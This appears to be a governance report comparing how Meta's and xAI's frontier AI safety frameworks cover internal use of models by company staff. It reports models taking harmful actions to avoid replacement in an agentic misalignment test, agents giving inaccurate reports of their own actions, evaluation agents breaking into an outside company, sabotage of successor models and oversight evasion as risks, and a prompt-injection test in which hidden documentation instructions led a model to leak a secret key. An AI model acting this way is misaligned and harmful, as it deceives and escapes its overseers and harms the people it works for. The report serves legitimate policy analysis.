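# Silence on internal use in the safety frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller AI developers

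## What safety frameworks are and what counts as silence on internal use

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which the developer of a highly capable, general-purpose AI model explains how it will find out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The catastrophes are mostly biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

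Many of the promises in these documents take effect when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. But a developer can use a model long before that, and several frameworks contain little or nothing about what the developer's staff and automated research systems may do with it in the meantime.

### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes frameworks as policies that outline how a company manages risk and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of their content covers thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and conditions for halting. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a specified measure.

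Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how the parts connect. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave, to create a known threat. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A committee of company leaders recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

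Not every framework has all of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain a condition for halting deployment, and eight contain a condition for halting development. Anthropic's framework, one of those eight, has changed since METR's count. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally.

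Developers most often tie their promises to deployment, so the scope of those promises depends on what the word covers. External deployment gives someone outside the company access to a model through a product, an API (an interface by which other software can call the model) or the weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who holds them can run). Internal deployment makes a model available for regular work inside the company, rather than for testing. "Release" ordinarily means external deployment. A promise of safeguards "before deployment" covers use by the company's own engineers only if "deployment" includes internal deployment.

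The wording is loose in other respects too. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development. A missing sentence on internal use is therefore one gap among many, and may not be deliberate.

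### The Seoul commitments

In the summer of 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework. Most of the other frameworks exist because of a promise made that May. On 21 May, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these commitments, each company that had not yet published a framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies joined later.

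The deadline had an effect. By March 2025 METR could analyse nine additional policies, which brought the total to twelve:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three early publishers;
- Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon;
- NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 (a technology group in the United Arab Emirates), Naver (a South Korean internet company) and Magic (a developer of coding models).

The total was still twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the documents, then listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

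Since so many frameworks are meant to fulfil the Seoul commitments, the wording of those commitments on internal use matters. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits the signatories to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below them.

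The commitments do not mention a developer's own use of its models. In the two closest passages, the signatories promise safeguards against insider threats and security for "unreleased model weights", but both passages concern theft or leakage. The text defines "frontier AI" and even "home governments", but not "deploy".

The Seoul text can therefore be read in two ways. A lifecycle presumably covers every stage, so it must include a model that has finished training and is now used by the company's staff. But if "develop" means training and "deploy" means giving customers access, neither verb covers that model. The South Korean minister Lee Jong Ho avoided this ambiguity in his own statement that day by listing the stages as "design, development, deployment and use". METR's later *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example for companies to adapt, similarly covers models that a company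 will "develop, make available on the market, or use". Companies could easily add "use" to their own frameworks, but the Seoul text gave them no particular reason to.

### What happens inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to sell access to it in May. In between, its engineers use the model as a coding agent. They give it a task in plain language, and it reads files, writes and runs code, and corrects errors, often with nobody watching each step. This code includes the software that trains and tests the company's next model, and the agent runs on the same computing clusters as that software. If the company's safety framework applies only from external deployment, none of its rules cover this use.

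Internal use means any use of a model by the developer's own staff or automated systems, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. It includes testing, although testing is not internal deployment. It also includes staff use of a version of a released model that has fewer restrictions than the customer version.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs. It considered these the highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

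Misuse by insiders is the most familiar of the risks. Employees may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some can alter the model itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that once AI can automate research on a large scale, developers adopt controls strong enough to bind everyone with access, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this to the industry but does not promise to do it alone.

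A model may also do harm that no employee intended. Anthropic's main worry about such harm is sabotage. A model that a company uses heavily could manipulate the training of its successors, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise within the major AI companies well before it reaches governments or other high-stakes settings. Harm can also spread from a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. No customer was involved, and the agents were not doing regular work for staff. This is a reason to keep the broad term "internal use" alongside the narrower "internal deployment".

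The remaining risk is that if models do much of the work of AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. A rule that takes effect at release is poorly suited to this risk, because a model could help build its successor without ever being released. According to METR, six of the twelve frameworks cover the threat of automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, one threshold is met only when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". The developer is the most likely to use a model this way, so it would have to check how its own laboratories use the model to know whether the threshold had been met.

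### Grades of silence

This report sorts frameworks into four grades instead of just calling them "silent" on internal use, because a framework may mention internal use without requiring anything, or restrict who can access a model without restricting what the model does. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | What the framework contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No express mention of use by staff or internal systems | We will assess every model before release. |
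| Named without a rule | A mention of internal use that requires nothing | Risks may also arise when employees use our models. |
| Partly governed | A limit on staff access, or a measurement that bears on internal use, but no rule on whether or how the use may go ahead | Staff need a manager's approval to reach an unreleased model. |
| Governed by an operative rule | A requirement to assess, safeguard or decide on the internal use itself | We will complete a risk assessment before employees use a model for regular work. |

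Each framework is graded on what it explicitly says about internal use. General terms such as "development" or "lifecycle" do not raise a framework above the lowest grade, because it is disputed whether they apply to internal use. Protecting model weights from theft by outsiders does not count either. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include some security for model weights, so if that counted, almost none would be classed as silent.

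The same framework can get different grades for different risks. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a threshold for automated research needs approval before "external deployments and large scale internal deployments". The corresponding sentence for models that reach a misuse threshold, such as help with weapons, mentions only external deployments.

A high grade does not mean that a rule is good. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention that version 2 gives to misaligned behaviour during internal deployment but describes the proposed safeguards against it as inadequate. A company with a low grade may still monitor its internal agents without having promised to.

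Every grade also needs a date and a document name. Anthropic has issued nine editions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026, when it added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal duties in California and Europe. One framework may cover what the other leaves out. In August the company was also rewriting the older one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

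The grades don't cover timing, so a separate test is needed for whether the rule applies before internal use starts or only afterwards. In the coding agent example, an assessment due in March could stop the engineers from starting work with an unsafe model. If the assessment were due in May, just before the launch, the agent would already have spent weeks working in the company's code. A late rule can still reveal a problem and end the use, but it cannot undo a theft of data or a flaw that the model has planted in its successor.

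Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address internal use. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 requires the approval described above before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's version 2 covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic's July 2026 edition requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public. This deadline can fall after staff have started working with the model.

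## How Meta's frameworks treat internal deployment as a form of release

Unlike the developers that left the subject out, Meta addresses internal deployment in both of its published frameworks. Version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework*, dated 3 February 2025, lists it as one form that a planned release can take (Meta, 2025). In April 2026 the company renamed the document and gave internal deployment its own definition. Even where the texts clearly cover internal deployment, however, it is often unclear which rules apply to it.

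### "Release" in the 2025 framework

Meta's 2025 glossary defines "release" more broadly than usual, as any way in which Meta may "deploy, release, or give access to" a model. Its three examples are full release, which makes the model available for open research and development; limited release, which gives a few trusted partners access; and closed deployment, which covers models "deployed internally or in Meta products". An internal assistant for Meta's programmers and a public chatbot in WhatsApp therefore count as the same kind of release.

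Under the section on risk assessment, staff who assess a model consider the planned release, which Meta spells out as "internal deployment, limited release, or full release". Unlike the earlier list, this one doesn't mention products and gives internal deployment its own entry, but both treat internal deployment as a release. After the assessment, a leadership team asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model "for release". If internal deployment is a release, Meta's staff need that approval before they start regular work with a new model.

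Meta's rules on development do not cover internal use of a finished model either. Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and evaluating a model before deployment or release. An engineer who uses a finished model to fix bugs in Instagram is not developing it under this definition. If she uses it to write the training software for its successor, she is developing the successor, not the model she is using. A promise to stop developing a dangerous model would therefore still allow her to use it, unless another rule prohibited that.

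The 2025 framework also had limits unrelated to the word "release". It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Its scenarios were about people who use a model to do harm, so no threshold applied to an internal coding agent that sabotaged its successor without anyone's instruction. The framework mentioned automated AI research only as a capability that might make a model better at other things. The glossary defined "frontier AI" as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, although the introduction used "match or exceed". Under the glossary's definition, the framework did not cover a model that was less advanced than its competitors, whoever used it.

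### What "Do not release" would stop an engineer doing

The framework has three thresholds: Moderate, High and Critical. A model is at High if it gives significant uplift towards one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network, but would not enable anyone to carry the scenario out. The rule at this threshold is "Do not release", and the adjoining security column limits access to "a core research team". Meta must then bring the risk down to Moderate, where the rule is "Release".

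A later passage has a different rule for the same threshold. If a model turns out to be at High, Meta writes, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Unless the word "externally" is redundant, this rule may allow internal deployment.

Suppose that a new model reaches High for cyberattacks and the safeguards are not ready. Here is what each reading would permit.

| Who wants the model, and for what | If "release" includes internal deployment | If "release" means external release |
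|---|---|---|
| An Instagram engineer, as a coding agent | Barred | Barred, unless she counts as part of the core research team |
| A member of the core research team, to test or fine-tune it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A member of the core research team, as a coding agent for work on the next model | Barred | Allowed |

Under either reading, the limit on access keeps the model from the Instagram engineer. How strict the limit is depends on the size of the "core research team", which Meta does not define. The team could be a dozen people or most of a laboratory.

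The readings differ on whether a researcher may use the model to help develop its successor. This ambiguity matters because the access limit does not exclude the researchers whose work raises the risks of sabotage and runaway automation.

The glossary supports the wider reading, since Meta wrote it to help readers understand the framework and included internal deployment in it. In the glossary, only limited and full releases involve "releasing externally", so under the narrower reading, a ban on external release, taken literally, would not stop Meta from putting a High model into WhatsApp. Meta can hardly have intended that, which suggests that the later passage is loosely worded and should not override the table.

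The narrower reading has some support. Directly after the ban on external release, Meta promises to test the safeguards of models "not being considered for external release", and to take into account that fewer people can reach them. Meta evidently expected to use some models that it would never release externally. But those models could be at Moderate, where staff use is undisputed, so the passage doesn't show that staff may use a model at High. The wider reading fits the text better, though Meta could cite its own wording to defend the narrower one.

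By the grades set out earlier, the 2025 framework contains an operative rule on internal use if the wider reading is right. On the narrower reading, it governs internal use at High only partly, by limiting access. Timing is also uncertain. Meta would run its first evaluations on an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in training) and "typically" repeat them near the end of training, so results would often exist before staff began using the model in their regular work. But staff would have to wait for those results only if internal use counts as a release that needs approval.

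### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of the same policy, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta still cited this version in July and appears not to have published a later one by early October. It has promised to update the framework at least once a year.

The most conspicuous change is at the Critical threshold. In 2025, a model was at Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (one that would not occur without that model) and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Meta would then stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and look for remaining barriers between the scenario and an actual catastrophe. If it found any, it could add them to the framework and move the model down to High. Otherwise, development would stay suspended until Meta identified adequate mitigations.

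In the change log of the 2026 edition, Meta says it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". It adds that work can now proceed at every threshold once Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

This is less of a retreat than the labels suggest. The old requirement to stop was also conditional, and Meta could lift it after only identifying mitigations. The new edition requires safeguards that Meta has "defined, implemented and validated". The trigger is also wider. A model now reaches Critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta explains as being a material factor in the outcome, a much lower bar than being indispensable to it.

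In 2025 Meta said it would pause development while it investigated, but the new edition has no such default. The new edition is also less definite about how low the risk must be for development to continue. According to the body of the text, development continues only if the risk falls to the lowest threshold. The table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

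A less noticeable change may matter more for internal use. The 2025 table limited access to a model at High to a core research team. This was the only limit in the table that would have kept such a model from most of the staff under any reading of "release". The corresponding 2026 entry instead calls for "heightened access controls to model weights". Engineers can use a model through an internal coding tool without handling its weights, so Meta could strictly control the weights and still let every engineer use the model.

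However, in the 2026 edition Meta recognises for the first time that a model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has it. Its examples are harm during training and harm while staff build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. For chemical and biological weapons, the Critical threshold explicitly includes scenarios that involve "internal usage" and a model acting autonomously.

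### Five kinds of deployment

Version 2 also replaces "release" with "deployment" as the general term and divides deployment into five kinds. Internal deployment, which covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", is now separate from use in products. The table below shows, for each kind, who gets the model, which specific precautions Meta attaches, and whether Meta must publish a preparedness report, its public account of a model's risks and safeguards.

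| Kind of deployment | Who gets the model | Specific precautions beforehand | Preparedness report required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta personnel only | Cyber tests on the base model | No |
| Limited deployment | Vetted outside parties | Proof of safeguards if chemical or biological risk is high | No |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users | The same proof, and a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones | No |
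| Closed release | Users of Meta's products | The same proof, and cyber tests with added tools | Yes |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | The same proof, and cyber tests after fine-tuning | Yes |

The precautions for internal deployment are the weakest in the table, and there is a case for that when the risk is misuse. Meta argues that cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks are more likely to come from hostile users of closed or open models than from its own staff. A company can identify and dismiss its employees, but it knows much less about a chatbot's users and cannot take back weights that strangers have downloaded.

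Meta acknowledges that the same argument does not apply to loss of control, writing that such risks "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". One would therefore expect precautions against loss of control to be equally strict for every type of deployment and to start with internal deployment, which normally comes first.

Meta's tests for loss of control have two stages. A model moves to the second stage if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. The second stage tests harder abilities, such as doing research tasks typical of a senior engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta, or evading the systems that monitor the model. If the model does well enough to contribute to a threat scenario, Meta analyses it further to decide between a High and a Critical rating.

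But Meta doesn't tie these tests to the start of internal deployment anywhere in the framework. The mitigations it lists are mostly works in progress: expanding its detection systems, researching ways to keep models monitorable, and setting up mechanisms to track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress. In a part of the framework about emerging risks, Meta says it expects to need to monitor how its staff use internally deployed models.

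Meta's cyber tests for internal deployment also use a less capable setup than engineers at a software company would. For internal deployments and continuing development, Meta measures the capabilities of "the base model". For products and APIs it adds scaffolding and tools, and for open weights it also fine-tunes the model, because outsiders could do so. Meta does not define "base model". The term usually means a model straight from its general training, before anyone has taught it to follow instructions, but the contrast with products suggests a model without extra tools. On either meaning, engineers would go further by connecting the model to a code repository, a terminal and a set of tools, and some of them could fine-tune it as well. If anything, internal deployment calls for the tests that Meta uses only for the other categories.

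### What has to happen before staff start work

Several general rules in version 2 apply "before deployment". Meta assigns the model a threshold, which determines the measures required before Meta can consider deploying it. Meta then assesses the residual risk, the danger that remains with safeguards in place. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve the model. These two posts replace the "leadership team" of 2025. A model at the High threshold may be deployed only with validated mitigations. Since Meta counts internal deployment as deployment, all these steps should happen before its engineers get the model.

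Meta writes in the glossary that not all "actions or requirements" in the framework "apply to every deployment type". It doesn't list the exceptions for each type, so it is unclear from the glossary which requirements apply to internal deployment.

The sentence might mean only that a requirement marked for one type of deployment does not extend to the others. The general rules carry no such mark, so under this reading they would apply to internal deployment too. Meta's single example, that the framework identifies the special requirements for controlled deployments where they are relevant, makes this the more natural reading. But the sentence might instead leave Meta free to decide case by case that an unmarked rule doesn't apply to its own staff. The text doesn't rule this out, so a company under pressure to get a new model to its engineers could rely on it.

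The chemical and biological rules are again ambiguous about internal use. The general table says a model at High may not be deployed without sufficient mitigations, while the specific rule says Meta will not deploy it "externally" without strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. Meta's illustrative figures also concern external deployment. On BioTIER, a set of requests whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the requests include tricks to get around its refusals. Meta gives no corresponding figure for staff use. A Meta engineer might therefore work with a version that refuses far less, if the company judges that its controls on employees already make the risk moderate.

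Meta's rules are clearer for cyberattacks. Meta first tests the model on simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which it must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in a category, with ten attempts at each, Meta must also test it on more realistic challenges, such as breaking into a network of several machines. Until those tests are finished, Meta provisionally rates the model High for the deployment in question, and "such deployment will not be implemented". This hold covers internal deployment, because Meta applies the procedure to each deployment scenario and has specified how to test for the internal one. It is the most definite rule in either Meta framework that could keep a model from the company's own engineers until a test is finished.

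Even this rule, which applies before deployment, needs a clear point at which deployment starts, and the definition of internal deployment does not give one. A half-trained model is also "exclusively available to Meta personnel". A researcher who evaluates a checkpoint is doing development, but it is unclear whether internal deployment has begun if she then lets it write some of her code. Neither definition mentions regular work, how many people use the model, or what it can access.

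Meta sets a firmer rule for controlled deployment than for internal use. Before it tries a noticeably more capable model on a small share of its product users, it must carry out a preliminary preparedness assessment. If the assessment reveals materially elevated risk, Meta must put sufficient mitigations in place before it goes ahead. Meta's frameworks contain no such requirement for giving the same model to thousands of employees.

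Version 2 contains an operative rule on internal use, since Meta promises to "regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk" from it. Version 2 therefore gets the highest of the four grades. But the promise doesn't require Meta to assess a model before staff start using it. An assessment every few months would satisfy it, even if staff had been using a new model since the day after the previous assessment.

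### What the preparedness reports cover

Meta must publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release. The report must cover evidence of risks from earlier deployments, including internal ones. If Meta releases a model, the public may therefore learn later of something that went wrong while only employees had it. Meta publishes a report on a model that stays inside the company only if it thinks one appropriate.

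The first model under the new framework was Muse Spark, a closed model, although Meta had built its reputation in AI on open ones. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April, one day after the date on the framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, presented the framework and the model's safety report together, though the report is dated 28 April. Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding the technology behind the model, so any work its staff did with Muse Spark before April would have fallen under the 2025 framework, which did not define the term "core research team".

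Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that, with safeguards, the model's remaining risk is acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's consumer assistant. Without safeguards, Meta found that the model was probably at High for chemical and biological risks. In the governance section, Meta describes an earlier controlled deployment, in which a small percentage of product users had access to early checkpoints after preliminary assessments, but does not state when employees first used the model or who approved that use. For future models, Meta promises to report relevant incidents and monitoring findings from pre-release deployments.

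Some of the results do apply to internal use, because a model's abilities don't depend on who is using it. On programming tasks that would take a person more than an hour, Muse Spark succeeded 42.9% of the time, below the level of about 50% that Meta regards as a foundation for automating AI research. In machine learning competitions, it won a medal in 15.8% of attempts, against a threshold of 60%. If those thresholds are sensible, Muse Spark was not yet able to take over the work of Meta's researchers, which is as reassuring about internal use as about the product.

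The results on the model's behaviour are less comforting. In a test called Agentic Misalignment, a model acts as an agent and could pursue its goal or avoid being replaced by doing harm. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% ceiling that Meta's framework gives as an example. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two competing models, took none. Meta notes that agentic settings were not yet relevant to Meta AI. That is fair for a chatbot, but they would be relevant if an engineer ran Muse Spark as a coding agent inside Meta's systems.

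Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, takes this reasoning further. Contemplating is a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. "For this deployment", Meta ruled out the scenarios in which AI development accelerates beyond its control or a model evades monitoring, because users would reach the model only through a chat window. The finding may well be true of the product, but it does not cover internal use. A model speeds up Meta's research when Meta's researchers use it, and they need not be confined to the chat window. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own view that the risk of losing control is similar for every type of deployment.

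By July, Meta was assessing risk under conditions closer to those of internal use. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model that outside developers can reach through an API and connect to their own tools. Meta centred the assessment on the API and treated it as an upper limit on the additional risk across the model's "product surfaces". Outside developers with tools have much in common with Meta's engineers, but the engineers may also have a variant without refusal training, which Meta keeps for its evaluations, or access to the clusters that train the next model. The API assessment therefore does not set an upper limit on the risk from internal use.

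Muse Spark 1.1 shows that the hold on cyber-capable models could apply in practice. It solved 92.9% of Cybench at the first attempt, compared with 65.4% for Muse Spark. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag exercises that Meta mentions as a possible source for its simple tests. If the version for staff performed similarly, Meta could not properly have deployed it internally until the harder tests were complete.

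The July report includes a test that resembles an engineer's ordinary work. Meta gave the model 50 programming tasks and hid malicious instructions in the documentation that a coding agent usually reads, telling it to send out a secret key. A single attempt succeeded 24.2% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeded 68.2% of the time. Meta concluded that the model's own resistance was not enough, and recommended that deployments isolate the agent's workspace, restrict its tools and filter what it sends out. This advice is as good for Meta, whose code and keys are worth stealing, as it is for customers, but the framework does not require these precautions for internal deployment.

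Any assessment Meta has made of how its own staff use the Muse models would belong in a separate document, the internal-use risk report. Meta promises to base this report on monitoring and on evaluations designed for internal threats, which the public reports lack. It will provide the report only to "relevant authorities" and only "as appropriate". The arrangement resembles a duty in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026. The framework does not commit Meta to publishing these reports or announcing that it has sent one, so outsiders have no document that would show whether anyone at Meta assessed Muse Spark before the engineers began to use it.

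## How xAI's wording on internal use changed between 2025 and 2026

xAI, which develops the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI, has twice added and then removed text on internal use. In a draft of February 2025, xAI planned safeguards for internal deployment, but xAI (2025) left them out of the finished *Risk Management Framework* in August. On 30 December, xAI (2025) added one sentence on internal use to the renamed *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The next edition, xAI (2026), omits that sentence. It took effect on 30 June 2026 and still appears to be the latest in early October.

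The table sets out the wording in each edition that touches xAI's own use of its models.

| Edition | Wording on xAI's own use | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Safeguards "prior to broad internal or external deployment"; benchmarks adequate "for both internal and external deployments"; share of xAI's code written by Grok | Governed by an operative rule, but only as a proposal |
| August 2025 | Share of xAI's code written by its models | Named without a rule |
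| December 2025 | Review of internal use "before extensive rollout"; share of xAI's code written by its models | Governed by an operative rule |
| June 2026 | Acceptable risk as a condition for "the use of the model"; possible re-evaluation after "use or integrations into xAI's systems" | Named without a rule, unless "the use of the model" includes xAI's own |

### The February draft and what was left of it in August

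xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) is dated 10 February in its file name, close to the deadline in the Seoul commitments. In it, xAI planned safeguards against misuse before "general availability" and tests for misuse before "public deployment", and neither plan covered staff. But it planned safeguards against loss of control before "broad internal or external deployment". The difference makes sense because, as Meta later acknowledged, loss of control is about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind.

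Elsewhere in the draft, xAI defined adequate safeguards as Grok scoring within stated thresholds on the relevant benchmarks. One of these was MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when somebody presses it to lie. Others tested whether a model values power, wants to spread systems like itself, or resists changes to its values. xAI's example of a MASK threshold was a lying rate below 50%. If xAI had adopted that threshold, it could not have given its own engineers broad access to a new Grok that lied 55% of the time.

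But this never became a rule. Every threshold in the draft was a placeholder with an example beside it, and xAI mostly described what it "intended" to do. The draft also applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. This excluded Grok 4, which xAI later disclosed it had started training around September 2024.

xAI planned to publish an update within three months and took six. In the August text, the example for MASK became an actual criterion, with the same figure of one half. The plan for safeguards before broad internal deployment had disappeared, however, and so had the statement that safeguards are adequate only if the scores are within the thresholds. xAI wrote instead that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment.

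The only remaining mention of internal use was an item in a list of information that xAI "may publish". Under the label "Internal AI usage", xAI proposed to measure the percentage of its code or pull requests (suggested changes to shared code) that came from its own models. The item had been in the February draft and stayed until the June 2026 edition.

The share of xAI's code that Grok writes would be useful to know. A steep rise would be an early sign of automated AI research, visible before any new product, and METR did not count xAI among the developers whose frameworks cover such research. The share is still a crude measure. If Grok wrote 90% of the code and engineers read every line, the danger of sabotage would be smaller than if it wrote 40% and nobody checked. xAI was free not to publish the figure, and arguably free not to collect it, so the August edition mentions internal use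 without requiring anything.

### "Before extensive rollout"

xAI put out its next edition two days before SB 53 took effect and declared in it that the framework complies with that law. The new wording on internal use is a single sentence near the end: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout."

Oversight evasion means that a model avoids the people or systems that are supposed to monitor it. This is a sensible risk to single out because if a coding agent hid its actions from xAI's engineers, nobody else would be in a position to notice. xAI phrases the sentence as a description of its practice, but in a published policy that amounts to a commitment to assess internal use. The sentence therefore earns the highest of the four grades, though it is hard to tell what would count as breaking the commitment.

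xAI doesn't define "extensive". Imagine that 30 researchers run a new Grok as a coding agent with permission to change the training software, while 3,000 colleagues wait for a chat version that can only answer questions. Counted by heads, the chat version is the extensive rollout, and the review could come after the 30 researchers had been at work for a month. Yet they are the ones whose use could affect the next model. A definition based on what the model can reach would require the review before they began. As the sentence stands, xAI promises a review before internal use becomes large, which may be well after it starts.

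It is also unclear who would review an internal rollout. xAI assigns "risk owners" to mitigate the risks it identifies and to audit whether the company follows the framework. The February draft suggested one owner specifically for loss of control, who would be the obvious reviewer. The December edition contains no such example and gives no one express authority to hold back an internal rollout.

xAI also doesn't say what finding would stop an internal rollout. If the reviewers learned that a model had evaded monitoring in one test out of ten, xAI might delay the rollout, remove some of the model's permissions, or go ahead. It doesn't name a test for evasion, either. The two benchmarks it lists for loss of control measure lying and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give in to them. Its other main source of evidence is Grok's public use on the social media platform X, where xAI watches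 how the model behaves and invites people to comment. That may work for a released chatbot, but the public can't observe a model that only employees use.

### The numbers for "system deployment"

The same edition sets two much firmer criteria for what xAI calls "system deployment", both carried over from August. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its rate of dishonesty on MASK must be below 1 in 2. The framework sets no comparable threshold for an internal review, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same results and both would have followed it.

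xAI does not treat even its firm criteria as absolute. It says the expected benefits of a deployment may sometimes outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies, for example when a model with strong cyber capabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

It is unclear whether the two criteria also apply to internal use, because xAI doesn't define "system deployment". xAI first suggested the MASK figure for internal and external deployment together, which supports a wide reading. But in December it covered internal use in a separate sentence, which called for a review rather than a score. The biology criterion also fits customers better than staff. xAI relies on refusals and filters to keep Grok from answering the questions this criterion covers, and it runs versions without those safeguards to measure what a model can do.

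Extending the MASK criterion to staff use would have made little practical difference. On a corrected version of the test, which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90%. A model with twenty times Grok 4.6's rate would still pass. By July 2026, xAI was describing the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

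Grok did less well on a test closer to an engineer's daily work. xAI compared Grok 4.5's reports of its actions, such as making an edit or running a command, with the state of the files afterwards. The reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% and 38% for two competing models, but an engineer who asks whether the agent ran the tests needs a more reliable answer. This result is more informative about internal use than the MASK score, and no edition of the framework sets a limit for it.

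### "And/or the use of the model"

The June 2026 edition drops the December sentence, the code-share item and both numerical criteria. xAI now borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU Code of Practice. Its central rule requires the systemic risks to be acceptable before xAI goes ahead with a model's development, its "making available on the market", "and/or the use of the model".

The new rule is stronger than the old sentence in some respects. In December, xAI described a review without saying what would follow from it, whereas now it may not continue using a model whose risks are unacceptable. The rule has no minimum scale, so it would apply whether one engineer used the model or three thousand did. It also covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the December sentence gave only oversight evasion as an example.

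All of this depends on whether "use" includes xAI's own use. There is a good argument that it does, because "making available on the market" already covers customers, and "use" would add very little unless it referred to someone else, most obviously xAI. However, the phrase is borrowed legal language, so its appearance here doesn't prove that anyone at xAI was thinking about staff. The rule would earn the highest grade on the wide reading, but it does not under the stricter test that this report applies to general terms.

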